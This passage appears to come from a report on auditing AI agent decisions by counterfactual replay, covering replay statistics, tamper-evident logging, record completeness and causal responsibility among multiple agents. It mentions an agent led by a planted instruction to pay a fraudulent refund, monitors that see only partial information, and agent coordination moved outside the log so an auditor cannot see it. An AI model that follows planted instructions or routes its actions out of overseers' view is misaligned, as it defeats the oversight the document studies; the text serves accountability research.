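A factual replay can match the recorded decision and still take different steps from the original run. Khatchadourian examined records in which Claude Sonnet 4 had handled 50 invented errors in financial data, three times each. All three runs gave the same decision on 84% of the cases, but they used the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

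In one case, a trade had a negative price, and the agent chose to quarantine the record in all three runs. It called the tool for alerting a human only in the first run, and it looked up earlier fixes twice in that run but three times in each of the others. An auditor who compared only the decisions would count these runs as successful replays.

The 84% may overstate how often the agent repeated its decision. When the software could not find a valid decision in the agent's text, it recorded "quarantine" by default, and the logs don't show when this happened. Some of the matches could therefore be between two default entries.

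*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study, removed this problem and used newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model handled 100 cases three times. The study measured agreement as the share of runs that gave the most common result, which cannot fall below 33% with three runs.

| What the runs had to match on | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
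| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of the variation in the last row is harmless, because rewording a free-text reason counts as a different input, but some of it changes the evidence behind a decision. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order every time, but it searched the history of earlier fixes with different terms. One search returned nothing and the other two returned a record of 50 similar cases, yet the agent made the same decision each time.

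The path matters because a counterfactual is usually about a particular step. Pang and colleagues describe two purchase requests that an agent approves. In one run, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, confirms the budget and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget check times out and an informal override leads to approval anyway. Suppose the company claims it would have refused the purchase if the budget check had failed. An auditor who accepted the second run as a replay of the first would be testing that claim on a run in which the check had already failed and the purchase was still approved.

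Replay validation needs to compare decisions as well as paths. In three of Khatchadourian's earlier cases, an open model from OpenAI called the same tools in the same order each time but reached different decisions.

Pang and colleagues treat two runs as equivalent if they rely on the same required evidence, policies and authorisations and end in the same kind of commitment. That seems a better standard than requiring an identical path, which these agents would fail to reproduce about half the time, often for reasons that don't matter. But it is only better if somebody other than the provider decides which evidence is required, since a provider could leave out a step it doesn't want to discuss.

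Agreement between runs also cannot show that the record is complete. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs that had matched perfectly when repeated, and deleted either the first tool call or every tool call. The damaged records still matched perfectly because they were missing the same calls.

### When the system varies from run to run

A hosted system runs on outside or non-deterministic components, so the auditor cannot re-execute it exactly. Shah notes that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. A few matching runs do not rule out this variation. Khatchadourian calculates that a system which gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% will give three matching answers in 73% of trials and eight in 43%. A single refusal followed by a single approval could therefore be due to chance.

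Du and Chen's solution is to run both replays many times and compare the rates. Suppose the auditor runs each of them $n$ times. Write $\hat q_0$ for the share of factual replays that end in refusal and $\hat q_1$ for the share of interventional replays that do. The claim passes only if

$$\hat q_0 - \hat q_1 \;\ge\; \delta + 2\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest fall in the refusal rate that the auditor cares about, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of passing a claim whose true effect is smaller than $\delta$.

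The formula for $\varepsilon$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that an observed rate differs from the true rate by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chosen $\varepsilon$ makes this bound $\alpha/2$ for each rate, so both rates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At worst, the factual rate is too high by $\varepsilon$ and the interventional rate too low by $\varepsilon$, which exaggerates the fall by $2\varepsilon$, so the rule requires an additional fall of $2\varepsilon$.

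With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the required fall is about 0.31 for 200 runs of each replay and 0.19 for 1,000. If the refusal rate falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the claim passes with 1,000 runs but not with 200, and it needs at least 390 runs of each replay to pass. With ten runs or fewer, no claim can pass, even if the change turns certain refusal into certain approval.

The rule is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality must hold even in the worst case. With 200 runs of each replay, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the same fall would run from about 0.18 to 0.32, well above 0.1. A claim that misses the threshold is therefore unproven but may well be true, and Du and Chen report nothing in that case. Showing by the same method that the true fall is below 0.1 would require an observed fall of less than 0.006, even with 1,000 runs. Auditors of hosted systems therefore need an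 "undecided" verdict and should expect to use it often.

A pass can also prove less than the explanation claimed. If the refusal rate falls to 0.70, the stated change clearly has an effect, but the lender would still refuse the applicant seven times out of ten. Du and Chen designed the rule to establish whether an action contributed to some harm, which requires only a lower risk. Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan is a stronger claim. To test it, the auditor should also require the refusal rate after the change to be low, and no higher than $1/2 - \varepsilon$.

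If the factual replays end in refusal only one time in ten, the refusal rate cannot fall far enough for any claim to pass. In that case the recorded refusal was largely due to chance, and a letter that gives her income as the reason is misleading whatever the income replay shows.

The 5% limit applies to each claim separately. If a provider submits 100 false claims, an average of up to five could still pass, and the provider could publish those. The auditor therefore needs to know how many claims the provider tried.

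Repeating the runs cannot reveal whether the provider has replaced the model since the decision, because both sets of runs would use the new model. Du and Chen therefore also report an action-match score, the share of replayed actions that match the recorded ones in type, target and details. A low score means the system may no longer be the one that made the decision.

### Control replays

A replay may change the outcome only because of how the auditor ran it. To alter one entry, the auditor's software may have to rewrite a document, convert an image again or ask a model for a new summary, and any of these steps can affect the outcome. A control replay handles the case the same way but leaves the relevant content unchanged.

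In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about long videos. The agent selects frames, a vision model describes them in text, and the agent answers from the description. To test whether the answers depended on the frames, the researchers scrambled the frames and reran the later stages. The answer changed in 63.9% of these replays, but it also changed in 34.6% of control replays with the original frames intact. Scrambling therefore accounts for the difference of 29.3 percentage points. Without the controls, an auditor would have put the effect at more than twice its real size.

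About half of the variation in the controls did not involve the frames. When the researchers kept the text description and re-ran only the final answering step, the answer changed 17.7% of the time.

The average effect was very stable. Three independent runs of the experiment, each covering more than 1,200 questions, gave almost the same difference. Results for single questions were not stable, and an audit of one refusal is about a single case. With three replays of each kind, scrambling changed the answer no more often than the control did for 43% of questions. The statistical noise explains much of this. If $p_d$ and $p_s$ are the chances that the answer changes with scrambled and intact frames, the difference measured over $k$ replays of each kind has variance

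$$\frac{p_d(1-p_d) + p_s(1-p_s)}{k}$$

For a question with average rates and $k = 3$, the standard deviation is about 0.39, larger than the effect. Increasing $k$ to 10 broke the tie for 250 of the 372 tied questions, 180 towards an effect and 70 away from it. By Du and Chen's rule, with the same settings as before, confirming an effect of this size for one question would take 235 replays of each kind.

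A real effect doesn't show that the agent used the right evidence either. AlHamidi and colleagues compared the scores with annotations marking the part of each video that contained the answer. The scores barely beat chance at identifying the questions where the agent had retrieved frames from that part.

In multi-step runs, the simplest control is to redraw one of the agent's choices from the same model without changing anything. Shah uses this to measure how much the outcome depends on each step. However, redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so an irrelevant early step appears to matter if an important step follows it. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, which in the refund case is the decision to pay.

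Another type of control changes something that should make no difference, such as the reference number on a loan application. If the score changes, either the replay is faulty or the lender's system does use the reference number. Pang and colleagues tested their detector on seven invented purchasing cases, using 27 irrelevant changes and 42 relevant ones. It flagged none of the irrelevant changes and 36 of the relevant ones.

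The six it missed all raised an amount from 50,000 to 50,001, just past a policy limit, but the detector reacted only from 55,000. Such tolerance is a serious weakness when checking counterfactual explanations, because a search for the smallest sufficient change usually stops right at the boundary. The extra €9,000, for example, brings the refused woman to exactly 50. An auditor who rounds scores or ignores small differences would misjudge the cases that providers are most likely to report.

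### What a pass leaves open

A provider that expects replays can run them itself and send only explanations that pass. This benefits recipients, who will receive fewer false statements. But a provider with something to hide will then rely on true statements, like the lender's letter about income. Replay also tests only system counterfactuals, so a pass doesn't show what else would change if the recipient actually got a raise.

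| Problem | Does replay catch it? | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Yes | Two more years of work give 45, still a refusal |
| Wrong model version | Only if the versions treat a replayed case differently | A pass mark lowered to 45 changes the result for an applicant on 47, but not for the woman on 41 |
| Invented cause | Yes, if the auditor can compare scores | Changing the postcode leaves the score at 41 |
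| Selective choice | No | The claim about €9,000 passes whether or not the lender chose it to avoid mentioning sex |
| Withheld alternatives | No, unless the auditor thinks to replay them | Changing the sex entry gives 51, but the letter never mentions it |
| Effects in the world | No | A raise that takes two years to earn would also add four points for experience |

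## The records that replay depends on

An auditor who replays a decision starts from a record that the provider usually wrote, stored and handed over. If that record is wrong or incomplete, the replay can run without error and still give a false answer about the original decision. Wachter and colleagues asked for archived models or logs of the model's state, but a replay needs much more than the model.

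Suppose the lender wants to defend its false claim that two more years of work would have got the refused woman her loan. Her real record gives a score of 41, and two more years would raise it only to 45. If the lender changes her recorded income from €35,000 to €40,000 and her recorded score to 46, the factual replay matches the record and two more years take her to exactly 50, so the false claim passes. She knows what she earns, so she could expose the change, but only if somebody shows her the record.

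A lender can hide discrimination even more effectively by deleting records. In the earlier example of a hundred applicants, the lender approved 25 men and 15 women, and ten of those men got their loans only because of the bonus for men. Suppose the lender gives the auditor a formula without the bonus. Replaying all hundred files would produce ten mismatches. But if the lender deletes those ten files, the other ninety replay perfectly, and switching the sex entry changes none of the results. The auditor would conclude that the lender used this formula and that it ignores sex.

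### Six preconditions for a replay

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* lists six things a record must contain for a counterfactual replay to be meaningful. Leaving out any of them permits a particular kind of false conclusion.

- The exact model version. Without it, an auditor may pass a false claim, as happened when the lender had lowered its pass mark to 45. For a hosted model, the record needs more than a product name.
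- The full decision context, including the inputs, the tool definitions and anything the system remembered. Suppose an AI agent handled the loan and had a stored note about a missed payment. If nobody kept the note, the replay may still end in a refusal because of the applicant's income. An extra €9,000 will then seem to be enough, when the note would have blocked the loan anyway.
- Controls on randomness, meaning the seed and sampling settings, or at least a statement of how much the results vary. An auditor who doesn't know the settings might re-run a language model at temperature zero, get a refusal every time and conclude that the refusal was inevitable. At the original settings, the model might have refused only half the time.
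- What the monitor saw. A monitor is a second program, often another model, that watches an agent and can raise an alarm. If the auditor shows it the agent's reasoning and it raises one, the company may seem to have had a working safeguard. On the day, the monitor may have seen only the agent's actions.
- The permissions and policy in force. A company might say that its agent recognised a fraudulent refund request and turned it down. Without this part of the record, nobody can tell whether the agent declined to pay or a spending limit stopped the payment.
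- A way to recreate the tools and the environment. Suppose the refund agent, once the auditor deletes the planted instruction, looks up whether the parcel arrived. It did arrive, a week after the refund, so today's database leads the agent to refuse. The auditor blames the planted instruction for the payment, although on the day the parcel was missing and the agent would have paid anyway.

The factual replay would not catch the last mistake, because the original run never read the delivery records. A match between the replay and the original run shows that the record contains enough to reproduce what happened, but a counterfactual may need information that the original run never used.

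### How complete the records are

None of the six records scored in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* met the preconditions, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three of the records were synthetic, and one of the three real ones came from a test run with a mock model. The released software checks only the model version, half of the item on permissions and policy, and whether the record contains an identifier leading back to the run. No record could have passed, because the software's check for policy and counterfactual notes can return at most "partial", which counts as a failure.

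All three real records named a model, but none identified the exact snapshot the vendor was serving. Nobody had prepared the two public records as audit evidence, so the gaps show what ordinary logging leaves out, not that anyone failed in a duty.

The paper also proposes a score for how much of a decision a record can reconstruct. It divides the evidence into eight properties, such as the action taken, the permission for it and the policy in force. For each property $p$, let $R_p$ be the set of items that a full record would contain. The score is the share that the record has and ties to this decision:

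$$r_p = \frac{|\mathrm{present}(p)|}{|R_p|}$$

A full permission record has four items: the requested action, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict and the person on whose authority the agent acted. A record with only the action and the verdict scores 0.5 for permission. The overall score is the lowest property score, $r_p$, among the properties the claim depends on. An average would be misleading, because a record with seven properties complete and one absent averages 0.875 but cannot support a claim about the absent property.

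The released software nevertheless reports an average of twelve simpler checks. Two public records, one from a coding agent and one from a web-research agent, both scored 0.458. The coding record included the raw messages and tool calls but not the name of any scorer or monitor, while the research record named a scorer but had incomplete messages and calls. The coding record would be much more useful to an auditor attempting a replay, but the average doesn't reflect this difference.

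*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), an earlier benchmark by the same researcher, measures how badly an auditor can go wrong by assuming that a record is adequate because it exists. Its 64 synthetic cases cover eight kinds of record in eight conditions. One condition leaves the record complete, and the other seven damage it, for example by removing the policy or introducing conflicting identities.

| Rule for accepting a record | Accepted | Wrongly accepted |
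|---|---|---|
| It contains a trace of the run | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| It fits a valid data format | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| It contains a ledger entry | 40 of 64 | 32 (50%) |
| It contains four standard kinds of document | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| It passes a validator for its own kind | 8 of 64 | 0 |

These percentages depend on how Solozobov built the cases. In each condition, a rule wrongly accepted either all eight cases or none, so 75% means that it failed in six of the eight conditions, and different conditions would have given a different figure. The pattern of failures is more informative. The first two rules accepted every record with the model version, prompt version and tool list removed, although a replay needs all three.

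A scorer that examined each property separately never wrongly accepted a record, but only 56% of its judgements about individual properties were correct. Its accuracy was lowest, at 25%, on what the agent had asked to do, been allowed to do and actually done. An auditor could rely on the scorer to reject a bad record but not to identify what was missing.

### Making changes visible

An auditor can't usually see whether someone edited a record before handing it over, so several systems make later edits detectable. They use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An auditor who holds the hash of the refused woman's application can check whether the file has changed since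 the hash was made, without having kept a copy.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the lender signs each decision record, it cannot later deny that it issued the record, unless someone else had its key.

To protect the order of records as well, a system can link them in a hash chain. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a chain in which the hash of record $e_i$ also covers the hash of the record before it:

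$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here SHA-256 is a standard hash function and $\|$ means joining the two pieces of text. Editing, removing or reordering an earlier record breaks the links after it. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) replaced, reordered and deleted events in 10,000 trials, and their checker rejected every altered log. This result is expected from the mathematics, so the trials confirm that the software works, but not that it would withstand someone who had stolen the signing key.

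A Merkle tree condenses a whole log into one hash. The system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the Merkle root, remains. With eight records, this takes three rounds. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that one of the eight records belongs to the log, the lender need only supply that record and three other hashes, so the auditor can check the refused woman's file without seeing anybody else's. The proof grows slowly as the log grows. According to *Right to History* (2026), earlier researchers needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

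A provider that controls the entire log can still hide a change to a record by recomputing every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that an auditor can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash kept somewhere else. The lender therefore has to deposit each root with an outside party soon after the decisions. If it later raises the woman's recorded income to €40,000, the log will no longer match the deposited root.

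Sealing a record does not make it true. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that lodging a hash shows that a file existed and has not changed, but not that its contents are correct. Nor does the hash show who wrote the file, which is why the signature is needed too. If the lender had entered a false income of €40,000 before sealing the log, every check would pass. Sealing early still helps, because the false entry is useful only to a lender that has already chosen its excuse, and early on the lender doesn't know which applicants will complain or what it will want to tell them.

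### Events missing from the log

A log can also have a perfect seal and still leave things out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the events that reach the recorder. In one of Shaw's experiments, a database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. Crashing the database in five runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. The hash chains still verified every time, because a chain that loses its newest records is shorter but still valid.

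Shaw prevents such losses by making the system save each record before it releases the decision, and return an error if the save fails. In 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, covering 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log. But 287 recorded decisions never reached the client and another 4,548 arrived too late to use, so a recorded approval doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. The method protects against accidents more than dishonesty, since a company could send some decisions through another system that keeps no log.

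Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no check on the provider's own log can rule out omissions. For example, a company may claim that a person approved every email its agent sent. The log could be identical whether that claim is true or the agent also sent an unapproved email that nobody logged. Any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, so it can never safely confirm the claim. Refuting the claim is easier, because one genuine email without an approval is enough, provided that the log of approvals is complete.

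The solution is to compare the log with a second record kept by someone else. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. For the lender with ten missing files, the second record could be the payment system, which would show 40 loans paid out against 30 approvals in the log. Payment records would not reveal missing refusals, because refused applicants receive no money, but the applicants' submission receipts could. Zhao's argument assumes that whoever keeps the second record is accurate and beyond the control of the team under audit. A gateway run by another department meets that condition if only one team is dishonest, but perhaps not if the whole company is.

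Few systems have a second writer. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for AI agents, and in all of them only the harness, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record. The study gave human and AI readers records from five harnesses running fourteen tasks. The readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. A convincing account of a failure is therefore poor evidence that the record behind it is genuine. In a test that Zhao cites, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all of them.

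### What an accurate record still can't replay

Even an accurate and complete log cannot make every part of a decision repeatable. Rhodes and Kang sort what a decision depends on into three classes. Deterministic dependencies always give the same output for the same input. Snapshot dependencies may change over time, but a saved copy can be used in their place. Uncaptured dependencies vary, and nobody saved what they returned. The table shows these classes for a lender that uses outside services alongside its formula.

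| Part of the decision | Class | What an auditor can replay |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring formula | Deterministic | Any change to its inputs |
| A credit report, saved on the day | Snapshot | The original decision, and changes that would not have affected the report |
| A hosted model's summary of a reference, saved on the day | Snapshot | The original decision, and changes to facts the model did not read |
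| A live fraud score that nobody saved | Uncaptured | Nothing that depends on the score |

The limits in the last column matter most for counterfactuals. Rhodes and Kang prove that a replay reproduces the original result if the software is deterministic and the record lists everything the result depended on. Their proof does not extend to counterfactuals, because changing the case may also change a request whose response was saved, and the saved response may not fit the new request.

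Software may also depend on something that nobody declared, such as the time of day. Rhodes and Kang concede that their checker cannot discover this from the log, because everything declared there is consistent. A factual replay may reveal the dependency by producing a different result, so it is worth trying one soon after the decision, while engineers can still find the cause.

### The case-level file

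The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay from March 2026 by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a practical way to test whether an organisation keeps adequate records. An examiner asks for the file on one recent case in which an AI system changed the outcome, and the organisation has to produce it within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, to be adjusted for risk. The file has four parts:

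- a timestamped trail of the input, the system's output, any human edits and the action taken
- the system in force, including the model or build, its instructions, its main settings and the approvals for major changes
- the information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from
- the person responsible for review, the checks they made, and any later changes with the reasons for them.

An organisation that can't produce the file has not necessarily done anything wrong, but it must fix the gap and retake the test. The test takes little effort and catches a common failure, in which a company has excellent policies but no usable records. In Bouzoukas's example, a firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart but cannot show why its system gave a safety complaint low priority.

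The file is designed for a person to read and may not contain enough to replay the decision. It names the model, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a working copy, the random seeds, or a way to recreate the tools. Adding a factual replay to the drill would test whether the company has kept them. The examiner should choose the case, since a company would naturally pick one with good records. Some cases should be old, because a file from last week shows little about whether the company could replay a decision from two years ago.

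### Storage, privacy and retired models

Storage requirements seldom justify keeping an incomplete record. Rhodes and Kang measured about 1.1 KB of compressed log for a run with eight events, which is roughly 8 GB over two years at 10,000 runs a day. For an agent that reads a lot, saved documents and tool responses could multiply that total by ten to a hundred, to between 80 and 800 GB. A bank can easily afford that. Saving each record before answering slows a system down, and took about 45% of the server's time per decision in Shaw's tests. Even so, one customer organisation could typically make 58 decisions a second on a single laptop.

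Privacy is a harder problem because the details needed for replay are often the most sensitive. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event and lets the operator disclose events one at a time. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents after a set period but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. This satisfies a request for deletion but makes replay from the log alone impossible. An applicant who had kept an exact copy of her application could still supply it, and auditors could use the surviving hash to confirm that it matched the original.

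Bouzoukas would allow companies to protect sensitive data through redaction, summaries or controlled access. Controlled access is by far the best for a discrimination complaint. If the lender redacts the sex entry to protect the applicant, nobody can run the one replay that would show whether she was refused the loan because of her sex.

Retired models are the most serious obstacle to replay, because the lender cannot solve the problem by keeping good records. A lender can archive one copy of each version of its own formula, or of a model whose weights it holds, but it cannot archive a model that it reaches through a vendor's service. Once the vendor withdraws that version, the lender may know exactly which model made the decision and still be unable to run it. Solozobov's survey found that tools for dealing with silent model retirement neither kept a lasting record of each decision nor supported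 a replay.

A lender could ask for continued access to the model in its contract with the vendor, or choose a model it can store. It could also run the tests most likely to be needed later while the model is still available. For example, it could re-score every refused applicant with the sex entry switched and seal both results the same day. An auditor would have to trust that the lender ran those tests properly, but could check a sample of recent tests against the live model before the vendor withdrew it.

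## Replay when several agents contributed to the outcome

A replay can mislead when more than one agent contributed to the outcome, even with a complete record and a working copy of the model. Replays test whether the outcome would have occurred without X, which lawyers call the but-for test. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) notes that this test is standard in law but fails in some well-known cases.

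### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with AI agents from several vendors. An identity agent and an affordability agent both reject an applicant, and either rejection is enough for a refusal. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If an auditor deletes either rejection alone and replays the case, the lender still refuses the applicant. Each vendor can therefore truthfully say that its agent made no difference, and cite the replay as proof. Together, the two statements suggest that neither agent had anything to do with the refusal.

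In pre-emption, one cause acts before another can. In the usual example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore does not count as a cause under the but-for test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

Singling out one agent for an omission requires knowing whose job it was to act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a doctor who forgets to treat a patient, who is still ill the next day. The patient would have recovered if that doctor had treated him, but also if any of the other 99 doctors in the hospital had. Omissions are also easy to overlook in an agent's log, because there is no message to delete.

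### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Halpern's 2015 definition deals with the first two problems by letting the investigator hold some facts fixed. An event, or a set of events, $X$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- $X$ and the outcome both happened.
- If certain other factors (possibly none) had kept the values they actually had, changing $X$ would have prevented the outcome.
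- No smaller part of $X$ meets the second condition.

Suzy's throw counts as a cause if one holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, because nothing would have hit it without her throw. Billy's throw does not count, because the bottle would have broken without it whatever one holds fixed. Neither of the two rejections is a cause alone, but changing both would have prevented the refusal, so together they form one joint cause.

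The degree of responsibility measures how close an event came to being decisive. If $X^*$ is a minimal cause and $W^*$ is the set of factors held fixed, each event in the cause gets

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X^*| + |W^*|}$$

where the bars mean the number of items in the set. The two rejections form a cause with two events and no fixed factors, so each gets $1/(2+0) = 1/2$. A single command that was necessary for the outcome gets 1. If an agent's messages appear in several causes, the agent gets its highest grade.

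Chockler and Halpern's measure, from *Responsibility and Blame*, is based on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each winning voter gets 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter gets 1. These degrees are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one, so a degree of 1/2 for a vendor's agent does not show that the vendor owes half the compensation. Halpern concedes that the measure is naive, and mentions an alternative that falls faster and would give each 11–0 voter 1/32.

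### How Audita investigates an incident

A replay can hold fixed whether Billy's rock hit the bottle only if somebody recorded it. A record of the two throws and the broken bottle would not show whether Suzy or Billy broke it. Audita, the investigation system that Du and Chen built for groups of agents, therefore requires each agent to record in a signed and sealed log what effect its command should have and which messages it acted on.

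An investigation starts from a declared outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita first checks whether each command took effect, and drops any that another agent halted in time or that a locked machine never carried out. It then searches the remaining commands, along with any required commands that nobody sent, for the smallest sets that count as causes, and grades those sets.

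Finally, Audita tests each proposed cause by replaying the incident without it. It removes the two rejections together in one replay, and for a missing command it inserts the command that the agent should have sent. Audita reports only the causes that pass this test (on a hosted system, by the statistical rule for repeated replays), so it should miss real causes more often than it reports false ones.

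When the log has gaps, Audita gives a range for an agent's degree of responsibility instead of a single value. If the log is missing one of two commands that were each sufficient for the outcome, the other agent's responsibility is between 1/2 and 1, because that agent may have acted alone.

Audita finds an agent culpable only if it was a cause of the accident and broke a duty on a registered list. An agent that skipped a required check isn't culpable if its command never took effect, because it didn't cause the accident. An agent that was a cause but followed every rule isn't culpable either. Separating causation from breach of duty matters because Du and Chen show that agents can manufacture another agent's causal involvement.

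### Results on mathematics problems

In their first experiment, Du and Chen had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier work on school mathematics problems, and planted faults in some of the runs. They scored each method by its responsibility error, the sum of the differences between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the true ones. If two agents each have a true degree of 1/2 and a method assigns zero to both, its error is 1.

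The deployable version of Audita, which does not use the correct answers to the problems, had an average error of 0.159. Asking a language model to read the whole log and judge who was at fault gave an error of 0.589. Changing one step at a time, as in Shah's basic method, gave 0.408. Shapley values, which average an agent's effect over all combinations of the other agents, came closest to Audita at 0.223. With the smallest language model tested, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita, by 0.041 to 0.111.

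Audita's advantage over the one-step method came entirely from its list of duties. Without the list, its error was 0.408, the same as the one-step method's. But the true degrees took the same duties into account, so Audita scored better by applying the standard that defined the right answer.

In 138 of the experiment's 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were both responsible, so blaming only one agent would have been wrong. Du and Chen had expected very few failures to have joint causes. In these cases, the solver made a mistake and the aggregator did not perform a duty that would have prevented the failure. The count would be lower if the aggregator had no such duty.

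This is a problem for benchmarks that plant one error and treat it as the answer. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made by exactly replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. The method establishes where the run went wrong, but not whether another agent should have caught the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows for several perspectives on the same failure.

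Someone reading finished logs can also mistake a correlation for a cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that, in a set of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the test cases delivered the attack that way, so the figure doesn't show that agents are especially weak at handling such responses.

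### Results on simulated accidents

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated accidents in a facility with several robots, based partly on 42 public records of real robot accidents. The table shows the average responsibility error over 300 accidents of each kind. The judge is again a language model that reads the whole log.

| What happened | Audita | Judge | One change at a time |
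|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, either sufficient | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Two commands, but one never took effect | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.667 |
| One command halted, a later one caused the accident | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A required halt never sent | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| An error passed down a chain of agents | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The first two rows show why it matters whether a command took effect. The two kinds of accident have identical messages and differ only in whether a lock stopped the second robot command from working. The judge gave the same verdict for both, which was nearly always right for one kind and wrong for the other.

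The third row shows an easier form of pre-emption than the Suzy and Billy case. The halted command would not have caused the accident even without the later command, so removing the later command is enough to find the cause. The simple method therefore also scores zero.

CulpaBench also includes 300 accidents with no culprit, in which an outside event caused the harm. Audita named nobody in any of them, but this task is easy for it, because no command leads to the accident and it has nothing to grade. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, named someone in every run, in all three formats tested, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. An investigator therefore can't learn from such a judge whether anyone was at fault. Qwen2.5-72B is an open model from 2024, and a current one might answer "NONE" more often.

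The benchmark's true answers come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. Separate code computes those answers, so the zeros in Audita's column are good evidence that Audita implements the theory correctly, but not that the theory is right. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proposes a rival definition and discusses an example where Halpern agrees that his 2015 definition gives the wrong result. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several other accounts, the latest from 2025.

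The value of 1/2 for two sufficient commands depends heavily on the theory. The result for accidents with no culprit depends on it much less, since any sensible account would clear agents whose commands played no part. None of the 42 accident records contained two sufficient commands, and Du and Chen took that structure from legal and philosophical writing.

Audita's advantage also disappears when nobody can re-run the incident. On an older benchmark of 184 fixed logs, a reduced version of Audita that could only read the logs picked the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges.

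### What Audita assumes

Audita's guarantees depend on the assumptions that every component can be re-run exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the log, and that nobody steals a signing key.

Exact re-running can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. An auditor therefore has to compare replays with the original run, not only with each other. Comparing only final results would have missed the differences, because those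 results matched every time.

Audita misses any coordination that happens outside the log. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination out of the log, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita still did not assign too much to any agent. Clearing an agent therefore means only that the recorded evidence doesn't implicate it.

Each additional candidate command also roughly doubles the search time. Eight candidates took about a second and 14 took about a minute. At that rate, 20 would take more than an hour and 30 about 47 days. Audita handles only outcomes that occur at a definite moment, so it can't examine harm that builds up gradually. Nobody has yet tested it on physical robots.

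Another limit is that a solver can make an honest mistake, following every rule and reasoning consistently but still getting the wrong answer. Du and Chen prove that no rule based only on the record can catch all such mistakes without also condemning agents that did their duty. To catch them, the auditor would have to know the right answer, which in effect means solving the problem again.

### Choosing the duty standard afterwards

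In the experiment that matters most for rationalisation, Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the registered duties. The degrees of responsibility did not change, but the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

Suppose a routing agent sends a robot down a corridor where someone is working, and a speed agent sets its speed to 1.5 metres a second. The robot hits the worker. Replays show that removing either command would have prevented the accident, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the rules allow any route but limit speed to 1 metre a second, only the speed agent is culpable. If they instead allow 2 metres a second but ban routes through occupied corridors, only the routing agent is culpable. Both sets of rules are reasonable, and the replays are the same under each, so replays alone cannot determine which agent is culpable.

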